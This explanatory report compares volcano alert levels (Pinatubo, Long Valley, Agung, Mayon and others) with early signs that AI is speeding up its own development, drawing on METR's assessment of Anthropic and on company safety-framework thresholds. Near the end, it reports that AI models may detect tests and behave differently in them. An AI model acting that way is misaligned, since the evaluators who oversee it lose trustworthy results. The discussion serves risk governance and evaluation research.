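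PHIVOLCS let some people go home sooner. On June 18, three days after the climax, it cut the recommended evacuation radius from 40 to 20 kilometers while keeping the alert at Level 5, and in September it cut the radius to 10 kilometers. Changing the zone separately from the level is probably the best way to limit the burden of a long alert, since it lets people in safer places return before anyone has to declare the danger over.

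Nobody knew how long the danger would last. The scientists advised that eruptions could continue for several years, because they had at Mount St. Helens. A later review of other very large eruptions suggested that they tend to be fairly short, but there were enough exceptions that the team didn't change its advice.

### Five months at Level 5

Earthquakes and tremor returned to Pinatubo on July 3, 1992. PHIVOLCS raised the alert level to 3 on July 6, according to Punongbayan and colleagues, or on July 9, according to Tayag and colleagues. On July 14, magma reached the surface and a lava dome began to grow in the crater lake. The scientists did not expect a repeat of the 1991 eruption, but the 1991 alert table still assigned Level 5 to any growing dome, so PHIVOLCS went directly from 3 to 5.

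The dome grew until October 30, and the alert stayed at Level 5 until December 9, almost five months in all. People around the volcano could see no eruption, only steam explosions on the lower slopes, where rain and mudflows met the still-hot deposits of 1991. These looked like eruptions, but when people asked whether they were the reason for Level 5, PHIVOLCS had to say no. Punongbayan and colleagues think they probably lost some of the credibility they had earned in 1991 because the alert lasted so long.

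The level also reminded people of the wide evacuations of 1991. Although PHIVOLCS recommended keeping only the inner 10 kilometers clear this time, one municipal council ordered people out of the area between 10 and 20 kilometers from the volcano. Some of them stayed in evacuation centers for about three months. Shortly before, a radio announcer had made matters worse by reporting, supposedly on the authority of PHIVOLCS, that Pinatubo would erupt within 72 hours. Some people stayed home from work or school for days.

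PHIVOLCS revised the table on the day it finally lowered the level.

| Level | Meaning in May 1991 | Meaning from December 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues | New or renewed eruption possible, probably within days to weeks |
| 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | Magma at or near the surface; large explosive eruption likely, possible within hours to days |
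| 5 | Eruption in progress | Large explosive eruption in progress, with pyroclastic flows or an ash column at least 6 kilometers above sea level |

A growing dome or a series of small explosions now counts as Level 4. The wider time windows also make it harder for journalists to declare a forecast wrong after 24 hours. But the revision only partly solved the problem of 1992, because a slow, quiet dome would still have put Pinatubo at Level 4, which describes a large explosive eruption as "likely". None of the scientists thought one was likely at the time.

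Waiting longer before lowering an alert does not always prevent a reversal. On January 5, 1994, PHIVOLCS lowered Pinatubo's alert to Level 1 after continued quiet. It raised the alert back to Level 2 two weeks later and to Level 3 in February. No large eruption followed, and by late July the volcano was back at Level 1.

### Long Valley and the notice that hurt a town

In May 1980, four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the Long Valley area, and the center of the caldera rose by 25 centimeters (Hill, 2002, *A Color Code for Communicating Volcanic Hazard Information*). The USGS then had three terms for geological hazards. According to a USGS history of the system, a "notice" meant a potential hazard without enough evidence that anything was imminent, a "watch" meant that a catastrophe might come within months or years, and a "warning" was a prediction. The agency issued a watch for earthquakes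 in 1980 and a notice of potential volcanic hazard in May 1982.

A notice was the mildest of the three statements, which suited the uncertain evidence. A USGS hazard report described a tongue of magma moving toward the surface but said that nobody could determine whether it would erupt or cool underground.

Just before the Memorial Day weekend, residents of the ski town of Mammoth Lakes learned from a newspaper headline that tremors in the area "Hint at Volcanism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022). The article said that scientists planned to put the area on notice or watch, and that a possible eruption site was about two miles from town. The notice and the continuing earthquakes damaged tourism and the property market, the Los Angeles Times (1995) later reported.

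The USGS dropped the notice in 1984. A local politician named Flynn told the Los Angeles Times that he and others had lobbied for the change with phone calls and letters (*Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*). Peck, speaking for the agency, acknowledged many critical letters but said they "did not sway us". That may be true, but the definition of a notice included no time limit that the agency could cite. Its denial would have been easier to believe if it had published a rule in 1982 for when to end a notice.

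The Long Valley caldera remained restless, and in 1989 an earthquake swarm beneath Mammoth Mountain lasted eight months. In 1991 the USGS included stand-down rules in a new response plan. *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera* (2002), by Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues, went further with a color code whose lowest color, Green, means "no immediate risk." Green covers weak, minor and even moderate-to-strong unrest, so scientists can report a strong swarm without changing the color. These descriptions of unrest expire after one to three days.

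A broad Green level suits a large caldera. The USGS notes that unrest at these volcanoes can persist for decades or even centuries without an eruption, and no town can stay on special notice for that long. The drawback is that Green covers so much activity that people could miss a change. Rabaul erupted in 1994 after only a short period of renewed unrest, and the people of Mammoth Lakes would need to notice a similar change quickly.

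### Campi Flegrei, from evacuation to a permanent yellow

Authorities moved 40,000 people out of Pozzuoli in 1983 and 1984 without issuing an eruption warning, so they had none to withdraw later. But the state built a new district, Monterusciello, a few kilometers away, and many of the evacuees never returned to the old center, even though the ground movement had stopped by the end of 1984.

The ground at Campi Flegrei began to rise again in 2005. In December 2012, Italy's civil protection department raised the alert from green to yellow, the second of four levels. It was still yellow in 2025, when earthquakes reached magnitude 4.6. By then, the yellow level had applied both to slow uplift that few residents could feel and to shaking strong enough to damage homes.

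Officials have good reasons to keep the alert at yellow. They could hardly return to green while the ground is rising. Orange would mean evacuating hospitals and prisons in a danger zone of about half a million people, and helping anyone else who wanted to leave. Officials might have to keep that up for years. But after more than a decade at yellow, residents can't learn much from the color, so they have to follow the bulletins instead.

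### Agung, where the eruption came after the alert was lowered

Agung, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Bali, killed more than a thousand people in 1963. When earthquakes there increased sharply in September 2017, Indonesia's volcano agency raised the alert from the lowest of four levels to the highest in just over a week, reaching the top level on September 22. According to *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* (Syahbana and colleagues, 2019), more than 140,000 people left their homes. Many came from villages outside the official danger zone.

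No eruption followed for two months. The earthquakes peaked in late September and early October and dropped sharply around October 20. On October 29 the agency lowered the alert by one level. The first eruption came on November 21, and much stronger ones began on November 25. The agency raised the alert back to the highest level on November 27. Ash closed Bali's international airport, stranding tens of thousands of travelers. Lost tourism cost the island hundreds of millions of dollars.

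A longer stand-down rule would not have helped much. The two-week wait in Pinatubo's revised rules, counted from October 20, would have ended on November 3, more than two weeks before the first eruption. Only a wait of at least a month would have covered the lull, and nobody could have known that in October. Requiring a month at every volcano would also keep many more people in camps after the unrest had ended.

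The decision to lower the alert was reasonable despite the eruptions that followed. The agency lowered it by only one step and kept the area around the crater closed, so the first eruptions did not catch people on the upper slopes. It also still had its instruments and evacuation plans ready. The agency was late in raising the alert to the top level a second time, two days after the stronger eruptions began, but the eruptions killed no one directly.

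### Mayon in 2026

Mayon, in the Philippine province of Albay, has gone through nearly the whole cycle in one year. PHIVOLCS raised the volcano's alert to Level 2 on January 1, 2026, and said the next day that Level 3 was unlikely for now, according to SunStar's *Raising Mayon Volcano's alert status to Level 3 unlikely for now* (2026). It declared Level 3 on January 6.

Jaucian reports in *Evacuees head home as Mayon unrest eases* that local officials moved 4,108 people out of the six-kilometer permanent danger zone. The alert at Mayon lasted seven months. In February, PHIVOLCS (2026) held a seminar for local journalists on how to report the hazards, which may be a good precaution given the false radio report at Pinatubo in 1992. On May 2, part of a lava flow collapsed and sent a pyroclastic flow down one of the gullies. According to the AHA Centre's *Philippines, Mayon Volcano Activity in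 Region V* (2026), people within eight kilometers were advised to prepare in case the alert rose to Level 4, but officials did not yet ask them to leave. Preparing the next ring of villages costs far less than evacuating it and lets officials keep the evacuation small for longer.

Mayon's activity peaked between July 11 and 18, and the lava stopped flowing on July 22. Earthquakes had averaged 57 a day since January but fell to 13 a day after July 23. PHIVOLCS lowered the level to 2 on August 5 (Divina, 2026, *Mayon Volcano alert lowered to Level 2 as activity declines*). Mayon's table has no conditions for lowering the level, but PHIVOLCS waited almost exactly the two weeks that Pinatubo's revised rules require.

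The announcement said that the unrest was not over. The volcano was still swollen, its sulfur dioxide output was above normal, and sudden explosions remained possible. Officials ordered the evacuation centers to close the next day. PHIVOLCS still advised the public to stay out of the six-kilometer zone, but people live there, and in practice the alert level largely determines whether they are at home.

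Mayon had a small eruption on October 11, with plumes up to 600 meters high, and PHIVOLCS kept it at Level 2, according to the Daily Tribune's *Mayon Volcano* news page. At 11:53 a.m. on October 30, a stronger explosion sent ash 3,000 meters above the crater. PHIVOLCS raised the level to 3 the same day, and by the next evening officials had evacuated more than 1,400 people, according to Xinhua's *Over 1,400 displaced after Mayon Volcano eruption in N. Philippines* (2026). This time the level rose only after the explosion, which came 86 days after the alert had been lowered. No practical stand-down rule would have kept the alert raised that long, and families had spent almost three months at home.

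Schools were serving as shelters again by November 3, so some classes could not meet in person. The regional civil defense office said it would consider building tent cities if the activity continued, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *OCD Bicol, ikinokonsidera ang muling pagtatayo ng tent city* (2026). Tents would free the classrooms, and planning for them in the first week suggests officials expected another long stay.

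An evacuation can end before scientists lower the alert level if the local government runs out of money. At Kanlaon, another Philippine volcano, thousands of people spent almost eight months in camps after an eruption in December 2024. The Visayan Daily Star reported that the town of La Castellana could no longer afford to support its evacuees and sent more than 1,800 of them home about two weeks before PHIVOLCS lowered the level. PHIVOLCS moved from Level 3 to Level 2 on July 29, 2025, according to Digicast Negros' *Phivolcs drops Kanlaon alert level to two, 3,860 evacuees can return home*. The volcano had quieted by then, so the early return did no harm. A national fund for long evacuations would do more to prevent such early returns than a stricter stand-down rule, which a town without money can't follow.

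### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Many scientists and officials fear that a false alarm will make people ignore later warnings. For volcanoes, there is little evidence either way. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people through an alarm without an eruption and then a second warning, and such pairs of events are rare.

The closest evidence comes from surveys at Pinatubo. In 1992, Tayag and colleagues found that 92% of 130 residents responded appropriately to the new alert, but these residents were reacting after the 1991 warning had proved correct. They also lived outside the official danger zone and mostly needed only to stay alert, and Tayag and colleagues caution that the improvement since 1991 may be "more apparent than real". The survey took place within a month of the rise to Level 5, too early to measure any loss of trust over the following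 months.

One community about 15 kilometers from Pinatubo refused a mistaken evacuation order in 1992, even though officials had sent vehicles. Its people believed that their god would protect them. Some people had given the same reason for staying in 1991, before any false alarm. Someone who knew only about the refusal might have blamed it on the Level 5 alert.

At Pinatubo, some people evacuated a second time even though their first evacuation must have looked like a false alarm. By June 1991, several of the Aetas who had evacuated in April had gone home because nothing had happened, but they left again when the level rose to 3. This is an anecdote about the people who left, and nobody counted how many others had lost patience and stayed.

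Research on other hazards is more extensive, and the clearest evidence of harm from false alarms comes from tornadoes in the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. After adjusting for other differences, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a fairly typical difference between areas) went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so something else about those areas could explain part of the effect.

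Evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents of the South Carolina coast after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which both threatened the state in 1996 but came ashore in North Carolina. Experiencing the first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second storm. However, people can follow a hurricane on television for days and see it turn away, whereas residents near a volcano have to rely on scientists to tell them that magma has stalled underground.

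That difference matters because false alarms seem to do much less damage when they are explained. In *Hazard Warning Systems* (2000), a review of two decades of American research, Sorensen concluded that false alarms do not make people less likely to respond to a warning if they understand why the alarm was false. An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), had a somewhat similar result. Participants decided each night whether to treat roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly less frequent did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing did, and it also improved their decisions.

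None of these studies looked at people who had spent months in a camp. A false tornado warning keeps a family in the basement for perhaps half an hour, while the evacuation of Guadeloupe in 1976 cost a large part of the island's yearly output. An explanation can protect the scientists' credibility, but people who lost a harvest may still be unable to afford to leave again, however much they trust the scientists. For volcanoes, how long the alarm lasts and who pays for it probably matter at least as much as whether an eruption follows.

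Officials can also explain a lowered alert more easily if they start before the outcome is known. When PHIVOLCS raised Pinatubo to Level 3 on June 5, 1991, it acknowledged that it might have to lower the alert to Level 2 again. Pinatubo erupted a week later, so we don't know how residents would have reacted to a lowered alert.

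## What are the early signs that AI is speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their current models to write code, run experiments and analyze results for the next ones. If that makes research faster, better models will arrive sooner and may speed up research again. This process is AI self-acceleration, which the companies usually call recursive self-improvement.

### Three explanations of faster progress

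Faster AI progress can have different causes, just as volcanic unrest can be tectonic, hydrothermal or magmatic. Companies may be spending more and training models with more computing power. AI tools may have made researchers more productive by a limited amount, so that progress settles at a faster but steady pace. Or each improvement in AI may speed up research enough to produce a larger one. More than one of these can be true at once.

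Whether a productivity gain stays bounded or turns into a loop depends on how each gain compares in size with the one before. Suppose a new model raises research productivity by 10%. Researchers use it to build a better model, which adds a further gain, and so on.

| Round | Gain if each is half the last | Total | Gain if each is 1.1 times the last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
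| 2 | 5% | 15% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 17.5% | 12.1% | 33.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 19.98% | 23.6% | 159% |

The table simply adds the gains, although real percentages would compound. If each gain is r times the last and r is less than 1, the total approaches a limit:

total = first gain / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the limit is 20%. When r is 1.1, there is no limit, and the total keeps growing until something, such as a shortage of chips, brings r down.

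Early measurements may not show whether the gains are shrinking or growing. If each measurement can be off by 5 percentage points, a second gain that looks like 8% could be 5% or 11%, after a first gain of 10%. The difference is harder to detect when r is close to 1. The first three gains add up to about 27% when r is 0.9 and 33% when r is 1.1, but over time the first total levels off at 100% while the second grows without limit. Telling them apart takes several rounds of new models, and by then a loop would be well under way.

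### How much of the code AI writes

The most widely quoted sign is the share of code that AI writes. At Google, it rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Decoder also reports that the share is over 90% at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

This share can't rule out any of the three explanations. It shows that researchers use AI heavily, but a team whose code is all AI-written may still spend most of its week waiting for experiments to finish. The share also can't go above 100%, so it will soon stop changing, whatever happens to the pace of research.

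The amount of code is slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code as before coding agents, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much this increase would speed up research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the speed-up must be less than eightfold. But under standard economic assumptions, every model Kwa tried showed researchers working more than twice as fast.

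Kwa's result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the math but no second person did.

### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much its Mythos Preview model increased their output. The median answer was four times, though Anthropic thinks the real figure is a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the company for not saying what the question was or how long people spent answering it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

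A randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such surveys. Experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. AI made them 19% slower, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

A trial like this could in principle show directly that AI makes people work faster, which would rule out compute as the whole explanation. But when METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, a problem that gets worse as AI becomes more useful. The people who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It thinks AI was speeding developers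 up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

Even a perfect trial would measure the speed-up at only one moment. METR would have to repeat it with several generations of models to distinguish a bounded gain from a feedback loop.

### What AI can do on its own

METR also measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling time shrinks, models are improving faster. But training a model with more compute can also enable it to complete longer tasks, so a shorter doubling time doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

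AI research involves choosing which experiments to run as well as writing code, and experiments use expensive compute. If AI can choose experiments as well as the best researchers, human judgment would not have to slow research down, and there would be one less reason to expect only a limited speedup. But a model could gain this skill from more training compute alone, so the skill by itself wouldn't show what is driving progress.

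Inventing new methods is harder still. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. So in October 2026, AI could not yet run this kind of research project from start to finish. But this test covered only one technique, and AI doesn't have to do everything to create a loop, as long as it speeds people up enough.

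### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team (about 2.5 full-time equivalents) spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use.

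METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR based the published estimate on an index that combines many test scores.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
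| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

The 1.4 may mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or it may mean Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do.

Outsiders could not have seen most of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived. The faster trend becomes visible when the unreleased models are included. In the spring, Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was only one data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

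Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR examined whether faster growth in compute explains the acceleration and is confident that it does not. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is the only measurement here that largely rules out compute as the main cause, and it covers one company.

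A pace of development that doubled once and stays there would fit the data. Anthropic's earlier estimates of the speedup were at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7, and METR's was 1.9. These estimates are weak evidence of a rising trend because they share much of the same data and their differences are small compared with the uncertainty. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

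Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". The published conclusions are credible because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and could state its main findings freely, but outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

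### Why twice the progress needs much more than twice the research

Doubling the pace of AI progress is different from doubling the speed at which researchers work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a measure called effective compute, which combines increases in computing power with better algorithms. It is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model using only older methods.

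Suppose in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this a step further. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives

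pace of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labor every month. Cotra ultimately estimates that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and the company's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

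These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If labor mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the pace would take only about five times the labor. By Cotra's formula, the fourfold gain in the March staff survey would have made overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Each new discovery takes more work than the last, so whether the speed-up feeds on itself depends on whether better models speed up researchers enough to compensate. In the invented example, better AI raises r and diminishing returns lower it. Cotra thinks that simply extrapolating the current acceleration would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year, but that is a large conclusion to draw from about one year of accelerated progress.

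Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site, argues that AI can speed up its own development only so much. Training a large model takes months and building a data center takes years, so the steps that AI can't speed up limit the whole process (engineers call this Amdahl's law). If half of the time is spent waiting for experiments and AI can't shorten the wait, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Cotra's formula has no such limit, because it assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for scarce compute. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because researchers who choose their experiments better need fewer of them but still need some.

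### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the lab attributed that to more compute and organizational investment.

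On November 29, the Financial Times published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

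Both accounts could be true if AI is doing a lot of work that only keeps progress on its old trend. When ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more research every year to maintain its pace, and AI may now be doing that extra research. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so each release wasn't a further advance in ability. Something may also have changed after the October report.

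But the two accounts conflict over Argon. Kavukcuoglu credited the run of four models that included Argon largely to self-improvement, while the October report had attributed Argon's high score to compute and organization. The October report is better evidence because it is based on a measured trend, while press accounts of the interview give no figures for the effect. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview.

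The report's best-known figure, that about 88% of code changes still needed a human, is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it sounds. Huxiu reports that AI made 91.3% of the lab's code changes as of September. A change counted as autonomous only if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and 11.9% met that test. The other 88.1% therefore ranged from changes that needed only a few short instructions to changes that a person largely rewrote. An engineer who spends five minutes steering each change may be working many times faster than before.

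### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

The large AI companies have published frameworks that name levels of AI ability and the precautions for each. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. OpenAI set out its levels in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has covered AI research since its early versions, and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists AI research among four areas of severe risk. The table gives the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

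| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' behavior, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
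| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review, including before large-scale internal use |
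| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with stricter security |

The companies' thresholds differ widely. Anthropic's is progress at twice the normal rate, while OpenAI's Critical level is five times the normal rate. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's, the only one in the table that requires a halt. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, which means it had not reached its own acceleration level.

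Anthropic defines its doubling most precisely. Progress has to be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, is a substantial cause, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. This last condition is meant to distinguish a feedback loop from a limited gain. But the policy requires only that these causes and trends be plausible or likely, and the company can act on what it expects as well as what it observes.

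The policy doesn't require Anthropic to slow down when it meets the threshold. The measures in the table are Anthropic's own plans, and the policy describes the goals behind them as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It also recommends tougher standards for the whole industry, such as security that can withstand even the most capable states. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet those standards on its own, since a company that stopped alone might leave less careful competitors in the lead.

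### Anthropic decides that it has met its threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in an unpublished version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version.

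METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. The estimate was so close to two, and so uncertain, that "not yet" was misleading.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, according to the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic filed an amendment the next day, saying it had now met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on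 what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's policy allows a decision based on expected progress, and acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take months to build. However, an investor who read the filing and a customer who read the model's documentation would have had opposite impressions of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

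## Which lessons of volcano alert levels apply to AI, and which do not?

Several researchers and writers have proposed graded warnings for AI, mostly by adapting a scale from another field. Two proposals start from the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate the danger from asteroids. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* has six colors, from white to purple. A risk's color depends on its probability over the next 100 years, if experts know it. Nobody knows it for AI, so AI's color depends on how much prevention the risk calls for. In Science 2.0's *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do With It*, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposes that people estimate the probabilities anyway, in five broad bands, and argue about the numbers.

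*AI Development Readiness Condition (AI-DRC)* copies DEFCON, the US military's readiness scale, and runs from 5 down to 1 as the threat grows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is closer to a volcano scale, with five warning levels for losing control of AI. Level 0 means nobody has observed any sign of this in research, testing or everyday use. But the institute also lists models that change their behavior when they detect a test, so Level 0 presumably no longer applies and may never apply again.

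The volcano studies don't discuss AI, so any lesson from them is an inference.

### What carries over

Alert levels that describe the current state without promising a date should work at least as well for AI as for volcanoes. At Pinatubo, people mistook "possible within 2 weeks" for a prediction, and AI researchers disagree far more about timing than the Pinatubo team did. An AI scale could state how much faster progress has become and how much of the increase is probably due to AI, with any forecast in the accompanying text. But companies most need the forecast, because safeguards take months to build. Google DeepMind's partial solution, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is to build in a safety margin without naming a date. It sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level of ability, to flag models that might reach that level before the next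 round of tests.

Looking for several independent signs also makes sense for AI. At Pinatubo, the earthquakes could have been tectonic, but gas measurements pointed to magma. In AI, the amount of code produced, staff surveys and test scores can all rise together when a better model arrives, so they may count as only one sign. METR learned more at Anthropic by comparing test scores with data on compute and staffing. But small precautions shouldn't wait for several signs. After the deaths at Ontake, Japan let any single criterion raise the volcano to level 2, because closing a crater causes little disruption. Likewise, one worrying measurement should be enough to prompt extra testing of an AI model, while a long halt to development needs more evidence.

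Preparing an action for each level is probably the most useful practice to copy. At Pinatubo, the levels got officials planning while scientists still put the odds of an eruption at about even. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* recommends something similar for AI, with categories of expected harm and responses that companies specify in advance. The danger is that people start choosing a level based on the response it would trigger. Some New Zealand scientists held back votes for a higher level because they feared that response, and an AI company that would have to stop work has a much stronger reason to keep its rating low.

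The rules for lowering the alert level need the most changes for AI. A volcano can become safer by itself as magma cools or loses its gas, so observatories wait for a quiet period. An AI model keeps its abilities, and a few quiet months may only mean that the company ran short of chips. The level should therefore fall when safeguards improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a condition in November (quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Companies would stay below a shared limit until they reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

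AI has no equivalent of a volcano observatory that sets the alert level without a commercial stake in the result. AI companies wrote their own thresholds and decide whether they have met them. In nuclear energy, aviation, food and drugs, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. An opinion article, the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, calls for a weekly US council of AI company experts and security officials to examine incidents and near misses. The council would bring weak signals together early, but the companies would still be helping to judge themselves. Volcanology suggests that outside scientists should assess the danger and elected officials should decide what to do about it. Independence doesn't guarantee good judgment. The scientists in Guadeloupe had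 no commercial stake, but they still quarreled publicly and misread the ash.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Volcanologists can learn from hundreds of past eruptions, and from episodes of unrest that faded. AI self-acceleration has no such record, so there is no base rate like the one-half for volcanic unrest, and nobody can count how often a sign appeared before a runaway loop and how often before a limited gain. No earlier eruption of Pinatubo had been monitored either, but the team there could compare it with other volcanoes. For AI, the probabilities have to come from models and expert opinion, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field divided over whether such a loop is possible. Rating AI by the precautions it needs, as Turchin and Denkenberger do, avoids false precision, but people then have to agree on the precautions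 without agreeing on the risk.

AI models also differ from volcanoes in that they may recognize a test and perform differently in it. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. A reassuring result could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it detected the test, and repeating the same test won't show which.

The companies also hold the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what is happening inside AI companies. Anthropic published figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These figures help, but a company that chooses what to publish can also stop publishing it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges governments to obtain more of this information themselves.

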